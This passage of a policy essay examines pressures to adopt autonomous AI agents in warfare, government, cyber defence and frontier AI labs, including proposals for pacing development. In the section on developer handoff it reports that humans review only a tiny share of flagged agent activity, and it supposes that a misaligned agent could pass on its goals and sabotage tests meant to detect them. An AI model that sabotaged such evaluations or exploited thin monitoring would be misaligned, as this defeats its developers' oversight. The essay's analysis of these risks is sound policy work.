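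The United States is reorganising its forces around this reasoning. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Part of its mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

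### What drones have done in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of these arguments, because both sides jam heavily and use enormous numbers of drones. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Even so, they credited drones with roughly two-thirds of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

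Drones seem to hit their targets far more often when software flies the last part of the route. Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such software raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimate was made in wartime without a controlled trial, and the true gain may be smaller. If a plain drone costs $500 and the software adds $100 (both invented prices), the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 at a 15% success rate to $800 at 75%.

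But a pilot can choose the target before the software takes over. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An army that refuses to let machines choose targets can keep this gain, much as a firm can keep most of the benefit of AI while having people approve the results.

In its best-known drone operation, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, recognise targets and decide which to hit first. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at about 20, of which about ten were beyond repair.

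Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, an attack drone that Russia began using in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and there are no reliable figures on how often the drone picks the right target.

Drone swarms are still small. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) described a Ukrainian unit that had used them more than 100 times, typically with three drones and at most eight. People still picked the target area and authorised the attack, but the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. Three people could run an operation that would otherwise have taken nine, a large reduction for an army short of soldiers.

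Both sides also counter jamming without using autonomy. They fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which gives the pilot a connection that nobody can jam. The cable limits range and sometimes snags, but it keeps a person in control.

Activists seeking to ban autonomous weapons told reporters in November 2026 that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few places, but that no army had widely introduced such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the war so far, autonomy has clearly helped with flying, but its benefit in choosing targets is much less clear. An army that insists on human selection is probably at the greatest disadvantage when it has to search for moving targets beyond radio range, because the pilot may lose contact with the drone before finding a target.

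### The Patriot shootings

The strongest evidence against trusting automatic weapons comes from the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot crew destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile because its criteria were too broad. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the crew lacked the equipment to check with other units.

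A person did approve that launch. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar after receiving a warning that it had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot unit, and nobody was hurt. On 2 April another Patriot unit tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be ready while the system was in automatic mode. The system then fired without any further order and killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White.

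Patriot also did what the army had bought it to do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes in two million checks. The board recommended giving operators more control.

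Against an enemy with many more missiles, a fast automatic response would save more people, while the number of friendly aircraft at risk might be no higher. An army therefore can't decide how much autonomy a weapon should have without knowing how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft will be in the sky.

### Other military reasons for caution

Accidents can also damage a country's alliances. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that if autonomous weapons killed civilians or soldiers in a partner country, that country might restrict or withdraw American access to its bases and airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick hastily built weapons into causing such an accident. Gallego gives no example of this happening, but the United States depends on foreign bases far more than Russia or China does, so losing access would harm it more.

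Two autonomous forces could also start a fight that neither government wants. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American think tank RAND, describes a wargame in which both sides had such systems and their speed led to unintended escalation. One wargame shows only that this is possible. But slower decisions give leaders time to discover a mistake, which protects both sides.

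Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee that decisions get much thought. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. In the first days of that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear how much AI contributed to that error. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can check them.

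Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds on average. A large staff can check many targets in parallel, so each one may have received more time than that. The pace still creates pressure, because a commander who can strike 1,000 targets in a day will want to, and checking them carefully then takes many more people.

### Directive 3000.09

American restraint rests mainly on Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It originally aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, whether from software errors, poor communications, enemy hacking or human mistakes, according to FAS's *weapons autonomy*, published at the time. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and Breaking Defense reported then that the new version does not prohibit any particular weapon.

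The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Its makers must test it against adaptive opponents. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get new instructions. Of the approaches described for firms, the directive combines delay and restriction to certain tasks, but not outright refusal.

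People often misread the directive's phrase about human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then operate without a human in the loop. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That contradicts the researchers' reading, which the directive's text supports.

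American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. Just Security illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular group of enemy tanks, which scatter in the 20 minutes before it arrives. The commander approved an attack on that group, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the group.

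CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain (all the steps from finding a target to hitting it) as a weapon system, not just the individual weapon. This definition would cover software that recommends targets but leaves the firing to a person, as in Iran.

In the memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable AI. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one. It could have issued an update without publishing it, although a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

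Opinions differ on how much rewriting the policy would matter. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. This is a fair point about friendly fire, which harms the force that causes it, but it is less reassuring about foreign civilians, because an army that kills them bears only part of the harm. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy would soon be outdated and had to take account of what adversaries were introducing.

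Congress may decide some of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law and make it more specific, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for such rules in the final bill.

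Rules like these need people to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Liang adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that tests weapons by two-thirds. An understaffed reviewer either delays everything or approves it without proper scrutiny, and the pressure now favours speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force, who said in October that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

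### The Geneva talks

A treaty that binds all armed forces could protect the cautious ones if they fear falling behind. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations framework with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026.

At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members agreed to spend two more years developing a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting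 formal negotiations.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The result surprised few people, since diplomats had already doubted in September that the talks could overcome American and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

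Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland kept to it for years while war seemed unlikely, but decided to leave in 2025 because they saw Russia as a growing threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably be weakest among countries that feel threatened by one of those powers.

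Verification would be difficult even if every power signed a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may lie only in its software and its orders. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, though in practice an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn what it can do but not how its owners use it, and the owners could change the settings after the inspector left.

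Even battlefield evidence may not show whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Tamper-proof records of each decision would help, but few armies would show an enemy how their weapons pick targets. States may break a treaty when nobody can check compliance, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

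The same flexibility makes it easier for a country to hold back unilaterally. It can build drones that are able to attack on their own, test them thoroughly, and still require human approval until a war forces it to reconsider. It gives up little in peacetime and can respond quickly if an enemy goes further. But because it could drop its restraint overnight, its rivals have a reason to prepare as well.

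### Civil government

Public bodies rarely close when they fall behind, but tight budgets can push them to adopt agents, as at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In the first half of 2025 the IRS shrank from about 102,000 employees to 76,000, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog within the agency. In November Axios reported that the IRS was introducing Agentforce, a set of AI agents from the software company Salesforce, in its legal, appeals and taxpayer-advocate offices. The agents were to help staff find and summarise information, but had no authority to make final decisions or pay out money.

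The agency bought a product sold as agents but used it much like supervised AI, keeping people in charge of the decisions where a mistake would hurt a taxpayer most. It had a quarter fewer staff for roughly the same number of taxpayers, and no rival pushed it to adopt anything.

A benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month, but whose staff can decide only 9,500, will have 6,000 people waiting after a year, and a new claim will take about 19 days to reach the front of the queue. If supervised AI lets the same staff decide 10% more claims, they can handle 10,450 a month and the queue starts to shrink. The office doesn't need autonomous agents for this, but it might if claims doubled, which could happen if people start using their own agents to file claims and appeals.

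Officials also argue against delay when the AI is for their own paperwork. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a trial of AI for managing classified information and, in the memo announcing it, blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

Voters punish governments for delays, but can punish them more for automated mistakes. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit claims with tax records and sent debt notices without a person checking each one. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who was unemployed for six months and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the next six appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight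 while on benefits, and received a bill.

In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme used simple arithmetic, and a modern agent might well have detected the error, but an agent working across a whole benefits system can repeat its own errors just as widely. Also in 2021, the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority, which had used an algorithm to select cases for checks, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

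Public bodies face less competitive pressure than firms to adopt agents, but also less pressure to stop using bad ones, because the people they serve can't switch to another provider. If an agent sends out false bills, the people who receive them bear most of the harm, and a minister may not notice it for years.

### Faster attackers in cyberspace

Governments' rivals in computer security already use agents. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each attack.

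Cyber defenders already had little time to respond in 2024. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders that year took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. Waiting for an official's approval would be too slow for the fastest attacks and for some of the average ones. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, so even the Pentagon's cyber units do not have to put them through its special reviews.

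Another advantage of autonomous defence is that defenders can undo many of its mistakes. If an agent wrongly disconnects a laptop, the laptop's owner loses an hour of work. An agent that can do nothing more than disconnect laptops fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

### Who can afford to wait?

How much a delay matters depends on the decision. Let *p* be the chance that a suspicion is correct, *D* the damage that occurs if it is correct and the system waits for a person, and *W* the harm of acting if it is wrong. If the person would always decide correctly, the system should act without waiting only when

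*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

The figures below are invented.

| Decision | *p* | *D* | *W* | Harm avoided by acting at once | Harm caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at an apparent missile near a ship | 95% | 50 deaths | 2 deaths | 47.5 deaths | 0.1 deaths | Act |
| Bomb a suspected missile launcher | 80% | 1 death | 10 deaths | 0.8 deaths | 2 deaths | Wait |
| Disconnect a laptop | 5% | $20,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $95 | Act |
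| Shut down a hospital's network | 5% | $200,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | $950,000 | Wait |
| Stop a benefit payment | 30% | $300 | $1,000 | $90 | $700 | Wait |

People also make mistakes, as the Tornado's loss shows, so the formula somewhat overstates the value of waiting. Its result depends heavily on *p*. Over Iraq in 2003 there were very few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights, so an alarm was much less likely to be right than in the first row.

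Delaying adoption is riskiest for cyber defenders, because attackers test them every day and the attackers' tools keep improving. Defenders can start by using agents for actions that are easy to reverse, and see within months how often an agent makes mistakes.

An armed force at peace can wait longer, but it can't observe how far the delay sets it back. In a long war it may have time to catch up, as Ukraine and Russia have done by copying each other's drones within months. In a short war, such as Austria's seven-week war in 1866, it would have to fight with what it had. That risk is a good reason to develop and test autonomous weapons early, but a much weaker reason to let them choose human targets before anyone knows how often they choose wrongly.

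A benefits office can probably wait for years, because its claimants, unlike a military's rivals, don't become faster or more dangerous while it studies how agents fail elsewhere. Supervised AI can handle a moderate backlog in the meantime. The office is most likely to start using autonomous agents when a finance ministry cuts the staff who check the AI's work and assumes that software will replace them.

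## Can AI developers limit their own use of agents?

The companies that build the most advanced AI find restraint hardest to justify commercially. A bank that declines to use agents has higher costs than its rivals. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI that declines to use them also builds its next model more slowly, and it needs that model both to sell and to speed up later research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

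### What developers hand over

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI developers are delegating their own research to agents. It divides this "handoff" into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

AI developers have gone furthest in using agents for the technical work of building AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

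Agents now do most of the reviewing too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. People therefore see at most about one record in a million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need almost two years to read them at that pace, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

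People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues see early signs that this is changing, because Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But "leads" here means that the agent does most of the work from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The figure shows that agents need fewer instructions, not that they have gained authority to approve anything important.

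A misaligned agent could pass its goals on to the models it helps to train, and sabotage the tests meant to detect those goals. Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers can't yet rule this out, but are delegating this work to agents anyway because of competition.

### Why the last human steps are the most costly

Pistillo and colleagues explain part of this pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. It implies that when most of a process gets faster, the remaining slow steps matter more. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and agents do any step 20 times as fast.

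| Share of the work delegated | Time the project takes | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1× |
| 50% | 52.5 hours | 1.9× |
| 80% | 24 hours | 4.2× |
| 90% | 14.5 hours | 6.9× |
| All | 5 hours | 20× |

Delegating the last tenth of the work to agents nearly triples the speed, a bigger gain than from delegating the first half. A developer that keeps people in a few critical steps therefore gives up more speed as its agents take over the other steps. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

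The table probably exaggerates the pressure, because agents can't speed up everything. If 30 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for experiments to run on chips, the project takes 43 hours when people still do ten hours of the work and 33.5 hours when they do none, so removing people makes it only 28% faster. A developer that is short of chips therefore loses less speed by keeping people in charge than one that is short of researchers.

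### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

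As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Of the two measures, only this one limits Anthropic's own use of agents, because the company can keep using its existing agents for research during the pretraining delay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these measures, rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

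### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. The group predicts when AI could replace a company's programmers from how much AI speeds them up, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how often this gain in speed doubles and extend the trend. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the gain is 0.5, and two doublings would raise it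 to 2, making them three times as fast.

The delay has such a small effect largely because the model assumes that other research continues, so when pretraining starts, the company can use methods improved by six more weeks of research. The same group's model gives much larger effects for some other measures.

| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
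| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Runaway acceleration of AI research | About a year |

The two estimates for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

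These figures suggest that small delays compound only moderately. A 14-day wait eventually puts a developer 37 days behind, 2.6 times the original delay. Gould and Bostock point out that the developer's researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one, so the developer falls no further behind.

All of these numbers are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The group also expects full automation of AI research in 2027, and the effects would differ if AI sped up research less than the group expects. The group is not neutral either, since it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

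### Who pays and who benefits

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate of two to three days doesn't contradict this, because it measures a different loss. If the next model goes on sale six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of that model's sales and publicity, but its research hardly slows down.

Moving staff may hurt the company more. Anthropic had already assigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, but there were also rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors value caution.

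Restraint can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies often then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

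A developer's delay benefits other people only until a rival reaches the same capability. Suppose Anthropic is 30 days ahead of the next developer, which is equally likely to cause harm and does not slow down. A ten-day delay by Anthropic gives the world ten more days before any developer has the capability, but a 50-day delay gives it only 30, because the rival gets there first and Anthropic loses its lead.

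This calculation leaves out what the company does with the time. If six weeks of security work stops a thief from copying the model, the public could gain much more than three days. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

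### A pledge that changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In early 2026, it narrowed the conditions for delaying a model that could pose catastrophic risks. It would now delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

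The new condition is reasonable if a delay is meant only to postpone the first dangerous model, since a company without a lead can't do that alone. But it releases the company from its promise when the race is close, which is when rivals have the strongest reasons to take risks. It also depends on what the company believes about its lead, which nobody else can check. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the developers give in to the incentives, and that the race might not have become so intense if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

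Anthropic has continued to hold back at times. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. The two decisions that delayed Mythos and the next model's pretraining show that a leading developer can absorb a delay of weeks or months. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if it were behind.

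### The July petition

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single developer from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

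Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the petition's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one. The petition is evidence of what many insiders believe, but not evidence that they are right. Four months later, Anthropic unilaterally slowed down slightly. OpenAI had paused its own training after the Hugging Face incident.

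Many Americans also fear that any slowdown would help China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage comes mostly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not from being a few months ahead in research. If so, American developers could slow their research together without losing their main advantage. The argument weakens if China pools its chips while American companies compete with each other, or if export controls fail.

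### "We will if they will"

A developer that won't slow down alone can promise to slow down if its rivals do. If several make matching promises, they can all slow down at the same time, so none has to go first. But if each would still gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the promises need frequent checks.

Suppose two developers agree to stop training larger models, and an auditor reports every 30 days. If one cheats just after a report, it gains up to 30 days before the other notices and resumes training. A company with a 60-day lead can accept that risk, but one with a 20-day lead might fall behind. The same delay is more dangerous when research is faster. *AI breakout time* argues that the more capable models are when a pause begins, the less time a developer that cheats needs to reach dangerous capabilities.

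The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks conditional promises may be no easier to obtain than a pause, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). He suggests that one company stop its capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. This would limit the company's loss and let it define the pause to suit its own teams. Anthropic's delay is much weaker because its capabilities research continues.

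A promise is easier to check if it depends on a test rather than a rival's intentions. Under a scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research. Other developers are told and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

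### How outsiders could check

Most promises of this kind require someone to know how a company uses its chips. A developer could claim to be waiting 14 days while its newest model did research on computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports.

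In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the user, the model and the type of work. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could secretly use 21%, or two-fifths more than allowed.

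Evaluators inside the company could catch some of what the logs miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Some bank supervisors work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has since begun working with these evaluators. Their access is useful only if the company doesn't limit what they can check or publish. Pistillo and colleagues write that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and the evaluators had to drop a planned check of how much computing power went to safety.

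### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Competition law allows a company to slow down on its own. In the United States, rivals can generally also lobby together for a law that binds them all, but agreeing among themselves to slow down is much riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements between rivals to limit output.

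Concern for safety is a weak defence against US antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the ban could not be justified under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

European law is also strict about agreements on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement between AI developers would differ in that it would hold back a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public. EU law can exempt agreements that promote technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, but an agreement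 to slow technical progress does not easily qualify.

Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could cause antitrust trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. On a call with investors, the company had described the terms on which it would stop undercutting its main rival, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A developer would probably be safer tying its promise to a new law or an independent safety test.

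Governments can remove much of this risk. American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and Congress can pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, such as the one for medical supplies in 2020. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that some useful forms of co-ordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

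### Do calls for a slowdown serve the leaders?

Some critics think AI companies call for a slowdown to protect their own position. When Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June, months before it sold shares to the public, the technology journalist Tae Kim accused it of spreading fear, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. Amodei supports exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost, as Lawfare reports.

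A joint slowdown could be profitable for the leaders. Research is one of their largest expenses, and each does much of it because the others do. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company that cuts its capabilities research raises the share of its computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If all the leaders did this, they could sell far more of their existing products without fear that a rival would soon make them obsolete. Competition authorities worry about agreements to limit research for much the same reason.

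The safety concern can still be sincere, since a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public. Delaying alone is also an odd way to protect a lead, because it gives rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that by racing, Anthropic encourages others to race. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

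## Which rules protect cautious organisations?

AI developers that want to slow down mostly ask for a law that slows their rivals too. Other organisations could ask for the same, since declining to use agents puts them at a disadvantage mainly when competitors use them. Governments can require human approval, make firms pay for the harm their agents do, or favour careful suppliers in their own purchasing. Insurers and standards bodies also have some influence.

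### How each measure changes the accounting test

In the worked example, *g* is 4%, *h* is 1% and *q* is 0.5%, and the cautious firm's margin falls from 5% to 2.5% once its rivals cut their prices. The table, which again uses invented figures, shows how different measures would change this result.

| Measure | What changes | Net cost of restraint | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |
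| Every firm must have a person approve actions | *g*, *h* and *q* fall to 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Firms pay for the harm their agents do to others | *h* rises to 3% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| A certificate lets customers recognise careful firms | *q* rises to 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| A large customer rejects suppliers that restrict AI | *q* falls to −1% | 4% | 1% |

If a binding rule requires a human check, no rival can drop it, so none has a saving to pass on. The cautious firm also loses the premium it could charge for being safer than the others. Customers pay for the caution through higher prices. Liability and certification, like a tax on automation, leave the decision to each firm, so firms can still adopt agents if the savings are large enough.

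A rule protects cautious firms only if it covers every competitor that can take their customers, including foreign ones. Suppose a country requires human approval but lets in cheaper services from foreign firms that use agents. Prices can still fall by the adopters' full net saving of 3 points. The cautious firm is then no better off than without the rule, and its domestic rivals have the same problem. Even a rule that covers 90% of the market doesn't protect cautious firms if the other 10% can expand quickly.

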